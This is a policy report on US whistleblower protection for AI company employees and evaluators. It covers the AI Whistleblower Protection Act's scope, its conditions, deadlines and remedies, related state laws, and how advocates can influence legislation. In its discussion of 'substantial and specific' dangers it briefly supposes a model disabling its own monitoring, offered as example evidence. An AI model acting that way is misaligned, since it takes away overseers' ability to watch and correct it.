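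*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared damaging their reputations. This is relevant to company culture, but people who stay silent in a meeting might still trust an anonymous hotline.

Advocates have also interviewed insiders, some of whom didn't know their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. One expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. Interviews like these can reveal problems but not how common they are.

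Reliable figures will be hard to get because people who distrust their employer may also distrust a survey, and those with strong complaints may be the most likely to answer. Companies can also obstruct the research. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

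### The case that existing law is enough

The best reason to doubt that the gaps are serious is that most people who work on frontier models are in California, which has one of the broader general whistleblower statutes, section 1102.5. Advocates and officials sometimes overlook it. LawAI complained that a 2025 draft report by the state's AI working group described existing whistleblower protections without mentioning the statute.

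Sceptics can also point out that a great deal of serious misconduct involves lying to investors or the government, which employees can already report. The Justice Department has a pilot program that pays for some tips about corporate crime. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies that the pilot increases the risk of criminal consequences for interfering with whistleblowers. When the department's prosecutors assess a company's compliance program, they now also ask how the company uses AI.

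These are good arguments against the claim that AI employees have almost no protection. If an employee in California learns that her company lied about a safety test, some law probably covers her. But the sceptics have no good argument that the law protects an engineer outside the safety teams whose company is honest about a danger, or an evaluator whose organization loses its access.

Broad protection could also shelter leaks. AI companies have reason to worry about spying as well as criticism. The Free Press Journal reported that the OpenAI firings followed the arrest of one of the company's engineers, who had allegedly bugged an executive meeting room.

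However, this is mainly an argument against protecting disclosures to the press and private groups. A state could protect an engineer who confidentially tells the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law, or give an H-1B worker time to find a new sponsor, without allowing anyone to send model designs to an outsider.

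## What would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act change?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) would give this kind of protection to workers in every state. It would cover almost anyone paid by an AI company who tells the government or management about a serious danger, even if the danger breaks no law. It would not cover disclosures to journalists or private safety groups. Congress has not passed it, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

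Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, lead the House version, MeriTalk reported.

### Who and what would it cover?

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, but not unpaid advisers. It sets no minimum for a company's revenue or computing power, so it would apply to a five-person startup or a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as to OpenAI. It also wouldn't require people to work on safety, so the training engineer, salesperson and freelance tester whom SB 53 probably leaves out would qualify.

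They could report three things, if they reasonably believed them to be true:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

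The bill calls both of the first two an "AI violation", though the second need not be illegal.

Few federal laws deal with AI safety, so the protection for reporting violations is narrower than it appears. In early June 2026, for example, President Trump signed an order that asks frontier developers to let the government review models before release, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The reviews are voluntary, so a company that skips one breaks no law, and an employee who objects would have to report a danger rather than a violation to be protected.

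The protection for reporting dangers would therefore matter most. It sets no minimum number of victims and is not limited to listed weapons, so it could cover warnings that SB 53 probably leaves out, such as those about a chatbot that encourages suicide or a model that helps terrorists with conventional explosives.

The security provision is also broad. An engineer could report that the company stores its model weights carelessly, without having to show that anyone has tried to steal them.

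### Who could receive a report?

Employees could report to the U.S. attorney general, an "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or deal with the problem.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to an outside agency only if the agency is federal. The AWPA doesn't have this requirement, so a report to a state attorney general should qualify. A report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation may not, because the center is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. California's SB 53 probably covers reports to the center but may not cover reports to Congress, so a safety researcher in California who wanted protection under both SB 53 and the AWPA could write to the Justice Department.

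OpenAI fired three researchers in 2026 for talking to METR or Redwood Research. The AWPA would have protected warnings they gave OpenAI's executives about a serious danger that the company was mishandling, but not their conversations with the two outside groups.

### From a complaint to a jury

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. The bill's procedure comes from the aviation whistleblower law of 2000, reproduced in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. That law uses the same contributing-factor test that Trevor Murray met in his case against UBS.

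OSHA investigates the complaint. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, appeal to the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, and then appeal to a federal appeals court, according to an OSHA fact sheet. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who has no final decision after 180 days can usually take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

The bill allows several years for a lawsuit, but an employee must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, but the aviation law does. Teamsters' *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* gives it as 90 days, half the time Sarbanes-Oxley allows. An engineer who had heard that the AWPA gave her six years, and spent four months looking for a lawyer, could lose her claim.

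The deadline for lawsuits is unclear. Gitau and colleagues summarize it as six years from the retaliation or three years from discovering the relevant facts, "whichever is later", up to a maximum of ten years. The bill doesn't contain that phrase. Read literally, it requires a lawsuit to meet both limits, so an employee who knew immediately why she was fired would have only three years. But then no lawsuit could be filed after six years, and the ten-year maximum would have no effect. A court might therefore prefer the more generous reading, but filing within three years would be safer.

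A worker who wins a case would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the AWPA would double back pay even for an employee who reported only to her manager.

Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to protect a worker's job while the case continues. They describe the bill as offering relief only after the worker has won, but under the aviation procedure, OSHA can order an employer to reinstate a worker before the final decision. An explicit power for courts would still help, because a federal appeals court refused to enforce such an order in a Sarbanes-Oxley case, *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006).

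### What happens to contracts?

Workers could not waive their AWPA rights by contract, and an arbitration clause could not stop them from taking a claim to the Labor Department or the courts. This would help OpenAI's staff considerably, because they may currently have to arbitrate both Dodd-Frank and SB 53 claims.

The bill would not have solved Daniel Kokotajlo's problem, though, because it doesn't protect public criticism, and refusing to sign an agreement doesn't count as making a report. A developer could still offer departing staff the same choice between their equity and their freedom to speak publicly, as long as the agreement didn't limit their ability to report to the government.

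Even a void clause can keep people quiet, so Gitau and colleagues would also forbid agreements that an employee could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports. SEC Rule 21F-17 does much the same for reports to the SEC.

The bill also leaves unclear whether it protects employees who disclose trade secrets in their reports. It protects only "lawful" acts, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials covers only suspected violations of law. The AWPA calls a poor response to a danger an "AI violation", but that doesn't make the response illegal. If an employee sent Congress secret test results about a danger that involved no illegal conduct, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress could settle the question by extending the immunity to every report that the AWPA protects.

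### What is a "substantial and specific" danger?

The phrase comes from the law for federal employees, where Congress first used it in 1978. A Senate committee explained at the time that the law would protect a nuclear engineer who reported that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency wasn't doing enough for the environment.

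The leading case is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that she didn't have enough officers and that patrols of parks and parkways had suffered. A federal appeals court held that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and she returned to her job in 2011.

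The court considered the harm's likelihood, timing and severity. Likelihood and timing determine whether a danger is specific, and severity determines whether it is substantial. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. *Chambers* supports this view, since one of the dangers the employee described was traffic accidents.

But employees do lose when the harm seems remote. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the same court rejected a claim by a prison camp psychologist who had complained about the camp's arrangements for suicidal inmates, because it considered the danger too speculative.

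Some AI whistleblowers could face a serious problem if a court treats the likelihood and severity of a danger separately. Suppose a researcher thinks a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths, which is an expected toll of 1,000 people. The court might agree that the danger is substantial but still call it speculative. The bill's addition of "national security" to the list of interests at risk wouldn't change that.

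Evaluators with test results should have a stronger case. If a model due for release next week gives detailed help with a biological weapon, the harm would be severe and could come soon. That harm depends on a criminal using the model, but the dangers in *Chambers* also depended partly on what drivers and criminals did when there were too few police. A researcher worried about losing control of some future model would need concrete evidence, such as logs of the current model disabling its monitoring.

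None of these decisions would bind the Labor Department in a case about AI, but they are the obvious place for it to start because Congress would have chosen the same words.

### The company's response

Under the AWPA, an employee who reports a danger is protected only if they reasonably believe that someone has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. In their July 2026 proposals for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting this condition. They argue that it makes whistleblowers show two things instead of one, that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

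They somewhat overstate the burden, since an employee who reasonably but wrongly thought the response inadequate would still qualify. The condition most hurts people who report early. Suppose an evaluator discovers on Monday that a model can help with a biological weapon and tells her manager that afternoon, and the company fires her on Tuesday. When she made her report, the company hadn't yet had time to respond, so it hadn't failed to respond. She could argue that firing her was itself a failure to respond, but the firing came after her report. A colleague who waited a month to see whether management would fix the problem would have a stronger claim, so the condition encourages employees to wait, even though the law is meant to promote safety.

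The AWPA only stops a company from punishing the person who reported a dangerous model. It doesn't punish the company for having the model or require an agency to do anything about it. The condition therefore protects companies from very little, though employers could argue that a company already dealing with a problem shouldn't face government complaints about it. Congress should delete the condition because it could also leave the most responsible employees unprotected.

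### How much is double back pay worth?

The bill would provide double back pay, but it doesn't specify whether this includes unvested shares, which may make up most of a senior engineer's pay.

Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $300,000 a year, and $700,000 of her shares vest each year. Her company fires her for making a protected report. She finds no other work, the share price stays the same, and she wins her case after two years. She has lost $600,000 in salary and $1.4 million in shares, or $2 million in total. Her award, before interest and legal fees, depends on how the court treats the shares.

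| Treatment of the shares | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| The court ignores them | 2 × $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| The court awards them as ordinary damages | 2 × $600,000 + $1.4 million | $2.6 million |
| The court counts them as back pay | 2 × $2 million | $4 million |

If the court ignores the shares, "double" back pay covers only 60% of what she lost.

If a court ignores shares, the percentage of the loss that the award covers is twice the percentage of pay that the worker received in cash, so someone paid half in cash recovers the full loss. On the pay figures that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic's median engineer, the award would cover between 86% and 112% of the loss. Their estimate that a remedy without equity might cover only 20% to 30% would fit someone with 85% to 90% of their pay in shares. The gap is therefore mainly a problem for senior staff, who are also among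 the people most likely to know what a company has decided and why.

Finding a new job can reduce the award, because courts normally subtract what a worker has earned elsewhere. If the engineer had immediately found a job with the same salary but no shares, she would have lost no salary, so twice her lost salary would be zero. She would still be missing $1.4 million in shares.

Gitau and colleagues would define back pay to include "equity or equity-like compensation". They point out that a $600,000 award means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. Their wording might not cover unvested shares, because it still refers to pay "otherwise owed", and a company could argue that it didn't yet owe those shares. It would be clearer to refer to shares that would have vested if the employer had not retaliated.

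The main objection to doubling shares is that awards could be enormous, especially if the share price rises during the case. Congress could instead double the salary and award the shares once. The engineer would then get $2.6 million, which covers her loss and still makes the company pay extra.

### Evaluators and state AI laws

The AWPA would cover a freelancer whom a developer pays to test a model. It would also bar an evaluation organization from firing its own employee for reporting a developer. But it wouldn't bar the developer from retaliating against an organization it doesn't pay, for example by cutting off access to its models.

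Gitau and colleagues propose covering any person or organization that has access to a nonpublic AI system, or to safety information about it, under a written agreement. Those covered could sue directly in federal court if a Labor Department complaint didn't suit their situation. The ban on retaliation would also apply to any entity that could use a written contract to influence their work for the developer.

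This would fill a gap, but it might reduce outside testing. Developers mostly choose whether to let outsiders test their models, and some would sign fewer testing agreements if each one created a possible lawsuit. The wording could also cover an ordinary business customer with early access to a model. A narrower amendment could protect only people and organizations that test a model for safety, and let a court restore their access. Requiring developers to allow outside testing would solve the problem of voluntary access more directly, but that would be a much bigger law.

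The same proposals would protect employees who report violations of state AI laws. Without that change, an engineer who reports that her company has violated the safety framework it published under SB 53 might have no claim under the AWPA, unless the company had also broken a federal law or mishandled a serious danger. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would already give her a claim, but not double back pay or a guaranteed way to avoid arbitration.

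Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that protecting reports about state law would complicate federal law. The Labor Department would have to judge whether an employee reasonably believed that a company had broken a law that a state wrote and enforces. That seems manageable, because the department wouldn't have to decide whether the company had actually broken the law.

### Presumptions, fines and prison

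A 90-day presumption like California's would probably change fewer federal cases than its supporters expect, because the contributing-factor test already lets workers rely on suspicious timing. It would help most when an employee has little evidence besides the timing.

Under the proposal, the Labor Department could fine an individual up to $10,000 and an organization up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could pay up to $500 million for retaliating against one person. Gitau and colleagues argue that smaller fines wouldn't deter companies this large.

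The AWPA covers any employer that uses AI, not just frontier developers. A fine of up to 1% of revenue could in theory cost a retailer with $500 billion in revenue $5 billion because one manager demoted an analyst who had complained about a scheduling program. A fine that large is very unlikely, since the department could set a lower amount and would have to offer a hearing first, but the possibility would give opponents an easy example. A revenue-based fine would make more sense if it applied only to frontier developers.

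The criminal penalties would be even harder to pass. Someone who knowingly and willfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. Such dangers are the main reason for the bill, so the harsher penalty would apply to its most typical cases.

Several other proposals are more modest. One would protect people who help a colleague make a report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. Another would make it retaliation for an employer to withdraw a worker's visa petition because of a report, and the worker could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. To discourage people from filing weak complaints to stay longer, the proposal would require documents that show the report and what the employer did next.

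None of the proposals would extend the 90-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department. This is surprising, because a longer deadline would be one of the easiest improvements to make and would help almost everyone the bill covers.

### The defense bill

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) almost every year, so members try to attach other measures to it. On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed amendment SA 6115 to the Senate's version. The Congressional Record lists it among more than 200 amendments and marks it "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate had received but not yet considered it.

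Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment nearly identical to the AWPA and thought it was the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also write that it strengthens the AWPA by covering contractors, but the AWPA already covers independent contractors.

On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated. It is unconfirmed whether that text includes the whistleblower amendment, but there are reasons to doubt it. The committee says the text came from the bill it reported on June 16 and the one the House passed on July 22. Grassley and Coons filed their amendment eight days after the Senate committee had finished, so it can't have been part of the committee's bill, and there is no sign that the full Senate adopted it.

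However, negotiators can add measures that neither bill contained. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has divisions for water projects and forests, and one called "Other Matters". No division is named for AI or whistleblowers, but a short employment provision could be in one of them. Even then, both chambers must pass the final bill and the President must sign it before anyone has new rights.

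### The Great American AI Act and preemption

In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would protect whistleblowers, set federal rules for frontier developers, and preempt, or override, some state laws.

The draft's ban on retaliation closely follows the AWPA's and covers reports to the same recipients. It leaves out the separate protection for reporting AI security vulnerabilities but adds disclosures and conduct that the law for federal employees protects. That law covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety regardless of how anyone responded to them, so the draft may avoid the AWPA's worst condition. The federal law also protects employees who refuse to break the law. Lawyers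 would have to work out how rules written for government staff apply to a private company, including what counts as an "abuse of authority" at an AI startup.

The draft would also give whistleblowers a better place to report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would receive audits of the largest developers, and its director would license the auditors, which would make the director a much more plausible "appropriate regulatory official". If an auditor found that a developer's breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have seven days to refer the breach to the U.S. attorney general and to any state attorneys general who had joined the system. Outside evaluators have no such role today, and the draft would give it only to licensed auditors.

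The drawback is section 121, headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". If it displaced SB 53, California's safety staff could lose the anonymous channel and their state protection for reporting dangers that break no law. Employees throughout the company could lose protection under section 1102.5 for reporting violations of SB 53. General whistleblower laws like New York's should be safer, because they regulate employment in every industry rather than the development of AI models.

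New federal duties would replace some of the preempted state duties. A California employee could report breaches of the federal duties under section 1102.5, which also covers violations of federal law. But the draft's audit requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the preemption lasted longer, employees could have fewer violations to report than they do now.

The AWPA has no preemption provision, so it would add to state law without replacing any of it, which makes it better for employees than the draft. The draft offers AI companies a single set of national rules, so they have a reason to support it that the AWPA doesn't give them. But preemption has lost AI bills support before, as in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

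### What lapses in January?

No committee appears to have acted on the AWPA. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, listed the Senate bill's referral to committee in May 2025 as the latest action. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, listed seven co-sponsors for the House bill, six of them Democrats, and no action after its introduction.

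Chuck Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill. Despite this support and its bipartisan sponsors, the bill has not left committee.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | When this Congress ends |
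|---|---|---|
| AWPA (S. 1792 and H.R. 3460) | Introduced, with no known committee action | Both bills lapse |
| NDAA amendment SA 6115 | Filed in June; inclusion in the negotiated text unconfirmed | Lapses unless it is in the NDAA and the NDAA becomes law |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft released in June | The draft has no formal status to lose |

Members can reintroduce any of these proposals in the new Congress, but each would have to start over. If they reintroduce the AWPA, they could delete the "appropriately respond" condition and give workers more than 90 days to complain.

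## How does civil society feedback reach legislators?

If the AWPA's supporters in Congress reintroduce it in January 2027, outsiders will find it easiest to get its faults fixed before then, while a sponsor can edit the draft without a vote. After introduction, a change usually needs a committee vote or an amendment, and once both chambers have passed their versions, only a few negotiators can alter the text. Advocacy groups, researchers and private individuals can contribute at each stage, but the kind of feedback legislators can use changes as the bill advances.

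### Drafts and committees in Congress

Anyone can suggest a bill, but only a member of Congress can introduce one. An advocacy group usually starts by meeting the aide who handles the subject for a likely sponsor. The group can describe the problem, introduce people who have experienced it and offer statutory wording, as AIWI and CARMA did with their amendments to the AWPA. Congress's professional drafters then write the bill, so it may not include the group's exact words even if the sponsor likes the idea.

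After introduction, a bill goes to a committee, and most bills get no further. A letter at this stage is best sent to the committee with jurisdiction, which the sponsor may not sit on. According to Chuck Grassley's office, the 22 groups that backed the AWPA wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee has the bill. Any committee member can propose an amendment when the committee votes on the text, so a group that fails to persuade the chair can ask another member to propose its change.

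### The September 2024 hearing

Outsiders can testify before congressional committees only by invitation. On September 17, 2024, a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley heard from four people who had worked in or overseen AI companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, among the witnesses. The others were William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

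Each witness submitted a written statement, gave a short speech and answered questions. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) included whistleblower protections among six basic policies for AI, along with measures such as outside audits and transparency rules. Saunders asked for legal protections and "a clear point of contact" in government, and attached the *Right to Warn* letter (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). The letter had not asked Congress for anything, but it became part of the Senate hearing record when Blumenthal entered all the written testimony.

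Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to say more about whistleblowers. Saunders said that employees don't know which parts of the government would understand a problem or be able to act on it (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). He wanted the law to protect reports of suspected harm to society as well as suspected violations. Mitchell said she had to teach herself when whistleblowing was allowed, and suggested an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions.

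Toner connected the problem to the lack of AI regulation. Blumenthal restated her point, saying that failing to build safety features into a product may be legal, so a strict reading of whistleblower law might not cover someone who reports it.

A hearing can get a senator to work through an argument aloud, as this one did, while a letter can't. But hearings can be one-sided. All four witnesses favored regulation, and nobody in the exchange about whistleblowers mentioned that since 2022 New York had protected employees who report some dangers that break no law. An expert on state employment law could have corrected the impression that employees everywhere lacked this protection, perhaps in a written statement for the record.

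### Attaching a measure to the defense bill

Advocates who want to attach a measure to the NDAA have to start early. On March 27, 2026, With Honor Action (2026), a group that works with veterans in Congress, asked senators to consider 20 provisions, nearly three months before the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the bill. The group attached an explanation of each provision, legislative text, and contact details for someone who could answer questions.

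Two of the 20 provisions concerned artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as a person. One would add China's progress toward it to a report the Pentagon already writes every year. A senator can agree to a request like that more easily than to a new program.

By October 6 the House and Senate were reconciling their versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), so the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) dealt mostly with numbered sections. For example, the Chamber asked the leaders of both armed services committees to keep a section that extends a law on sharing information about cyberattacks and to drop one that restricts stock buybacks by defense contractors. The NDAA can include provisions that have little to do with defense, and the Chamber also supported measures on retail crime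 and export financing.

The whistleblower amendment came too late to be included in the Senate committee's bill, so its supporters had to ask negotiators to add new language rather than keep an existing section.

Groups can also try again the next year if a proposal fails. One plan on With Honor Action's list would preserve the service records of Afghans who had worked with the United States. Senators had put an earlier version in a package of amendments to the 2025 defense bill, but the final law didn't include it.

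### Constituents and the Whistleblower Ombuds

Members of Congress pay particular attention to their constituents, so advocacy groups also ask the public to contact them. A banner on Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) invites readers to sign a petition for the AWPA. A petition can show that a bill has support, but it won't help an aide decide which clause to change. An engineer who tells her own representative why she decided not to report a problem may be more useful.

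Whistleblowers of America, a support group, advises people to decide first whether they want legislation or oversight. Without passing a law, a congressional office can ask an agency about a problem or request an investigation by its inspector general. An employee of an AI developer who includes confidential information in a message to Congress is also making a disclosure, so she should first check whether a whistleblower law protects it. She can give some feedback, such as that a 90-day deadline is too short, without revealing confidential information.

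Few congressional aides specialize in whistleblowing. The House created the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds to advise House aides at the start of the 116th Congress in 2019, according to the office's *Annual Report 2020*. It made the office permanent two years later, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New Rule Prohibits House Members from Disclosing Identity of Whistleblowers*. The office trains House staff, advises them on individual cases, helps them set up procedures for receiving reports, and gives technical advice on whistleblower bills. It doesn't accept or investigate whistleblowers' reports or take positions on legislation.

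The office does far more casework than work on legislation. *2025 Annual Report*, by Devine, Jones and colleagues, lists 258 consultations on cases with 136 House offices in 2025, and one consultation on legislation. The Ombuds can advise an aide on how to protect the identity of an AI researcher who calls, but it can't lobby for the AWPA on behalf of an advocacy group.

Advocates can still use the office's publications, including its best-practice standards for whistleblower laws and a tool for finding the right House committee for a disclosure. A group that compares a bill with a nonpartisan office's standards will probably be more persuasive than one that cites only its own preferences. The office also meets regularly with organizations that support whistleblowers.

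### State legislatures

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and an outside organization that proposes or champions it can be its sponsor, as Encode was for SB 53. Other groups send position letters to the committee before it hears the bill. Committee staff then write an analysis that explains the bill, summarizes the main arguments and lists the organizations for and against it.

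Committee staff can include a good argument from a position letter in their bill analysis, which goes to every member of the committee. The analysis of SB 497, the bill that created California's 90-day presumption, included the California Chamber of Commerce's objection. A letter that arrives after staff have finished the analysis is much less likely to be included. After the legislature passes a bill, groups can write to the governor, who can only sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature.

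California also lets outsiders contribute before there is a bill. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier AI policy. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and invited comments. Comments on such a draft can influence several later bills, because legislators may borrow its recommendations and its description of current law.

Before a committee hearing in Illinois, anyone can file a witness slip, an online form that records whether a person or organization supports or opposes a bill. Filing takes a few minutes, and legislators can see who filed. A slip applies to a particular version of the bill, so supporters may need to file again after an amendment. Slips show how many people care about a bill, but written testimony or a conversation with the sponsor is a better way to explain a drafting mistake, such as the wrong section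 number in SB 315's confidentiality rule.

In New York, a bill can change substantially after both houses have passed it. The governor may sign it on condition that the legislature passes agreed amendments the next year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Negotiations like these have no public hearing or deadline for comments. To influence them, a group needs to reach the governor's staff or the bill's sponsors directly, which is much easier for people who already know those officials.

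### What makes feedback usable?

A comment is more useful to a legislative aide if it offers exact wording, a precedent in existing law and a reason for the proposal. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the Institute for Law & AI's response to California's draft report, provides all three.

The draft appeared to recommend protecting employees who report a legal danger only if the company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since weaker policies would leave employees fewer violations to report. They cited laws without this condition that cover federal employees, railroad workers and employees in Illinois. They also proposed replacement sentences based on the federal standard of a "substantial and specific danger".

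The experts could have accepted the objection but rejected the wording, or used the wording with a different precedent. They could understand the requested change without doing the legal research themselves.

The same method would work for the AWPA's short deadline. An advocate could propose a sentence giving workers 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, point out that Sarbanes-Oxley already allows this, and explain that a fired engineer may need more than 90 days to find a lawyer. An aide could check that in a few minutes. If the advocate only asked Congress to "strengthen the bill," the aide would have to work out how.

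A precedent is also useful because it shows that employers can operate under a rule. But it can carry over old problems, as the court decisions on speculative dangers show.

The reason an advocate gives for a proposal should also address the likely objection. Bullock and Arnold recommended a secure government hotline partly because it would protect companies' trade secrets. A sponsor can repeat that argument to a legislator who worries more about companies than about whistleblowers. Cost matters too, especially in the states. Harris told the Senate that California's budget deficit made it very hard to pass any bill with a significant cost, so an advocate there might do better to suggest training an existing hotline's staff than creating a new office.

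### Agencies have to consider comments

Comments on a bill have no legal force, unlike comments on a rule proposed by an agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, consider the comments and explain its final decision. If it ignores an important objection, a court can strike down the rule.

An IRS rule on the tax treatment of lobbying shows how this works. After proposing the rule, the IRS received written comments and held public hearings in 1994. It then adopted a revised version and described the main issues it had considered. Tax Notes' *Final Lobbying Regs* reproduces the agency's explanation of the final text.

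Legislators don't have to listen to members of the public or respond to them. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require policymakers to do either. Cassidy could have ignored the letter from the 22 groups, and no court would strike down a later law, even a flawed one, for that reason.

Advocates may get a second chance to give feedback when an agency carries out a new law. If Congress passed the AWPA, OSHA would probably write rules for handling complaints, as it has for other whistleblower laws. If it invited public comment on those rules, it would have to consider significant comments. But OSHA couldn't use the rules to change the statute. For example, if the law gave workers 90 days to complain, OSHA couldn't extend the deadline to 180 days because a comment asked for it.

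### How much can a charity lobby?

Many advocacy and research groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts to these groups, but the law limits how much the groups may lobby. By default, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS considers both money and time, including volunteers' time, but the test has no clear threshold. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption and owe an extra tax of 5% of its lobbying spending.

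Most charities can choose a clearer test instead, which counts only spending. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* explains that a charity opts in by filing Form 5768, and that churches and private foundations aren't eligible. The spending cap depends on the charity's size. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission can spend $250,000 of it on lobbying:

| Part of annual spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
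|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Fourth $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

Political Law Briefing (2026) confirms that at most 25% of the cap, or $62,500 here, may go to "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. The charity could spend the whole $250,000 on lobbying legislators directly. If it spent $300,000, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500. It would risk its exemption only if it greatly exceeded its limits over a four-year period.

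Much of what charities do for legislators doesn't count as lobbying. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a message to a legislator is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. Specific legislation includes proposals not yet introduced, so sending a senator wording for a new bill can count as lobbying.

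The exception for nonpartisan analysis covers research that fairly presents the relevant facts, even if it concludes that Congress should pass a particular bill. A charity has to make the research available to more than its allies, and it can't tell readers to contact their legislators. If it later sends the same study to its mailing list and asks readers to contact their legislators, its research costs from the previous six months may count as grassroots lobbying. The charity can usually avoid this by first distributing the study widely without that request.

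The exception for technical advice applies only when a legislative body or committee requests the advice in writing. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* adds that a request from an individual member isn't enough, and that the answer must be available to every member of the committee. Alliance for Justice's *The Technical Advice Exception* explains that testimony can qualify too, so if a legislator asks a charity to testify, the charity should get a written invitation on behalf of the committee.

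| What the charity does | Does it count as lobbying? |
|---|---|
| Emails a senator's aide to ask for a vote for the AWPA | Yes |
| Gives legislators a paper on AI whistleblowers that takes no view on any bill or proposal | No |
| Publishes a fair, detailed study that concludes Congress should pass the AWPA | No |
| Adds "write to your senator" to that study | Yes |
| Submits testimony against a bill on its own initiative | Yes |
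| Answers a committee's written request for technical advice on a bill | No |
| Answers one aide's emailed question with its opinion of a bill | Yes, unless another exception applies |
| Suggests rules to an agency under a law that has already passed | No |

Federal lobbying registration is a separate requirement with its own definitions. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, defines a lobbyist as a paid employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their time for that employer or client on lobbying over any three months. An organization with such an employee must register if its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 a quarter. The charity in the example would easily pass that threshold if it used its full cap on federal lobbying. An engineer who calls her senator in her free time doesn't have to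 register, because she isn't paid to do it.

### Companies use the same channels

AI companies and their trade groups also meet sponsors, write letters, suggest wording and testify, but with much larger budgets. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That is about the example charity's annual cap every four days.

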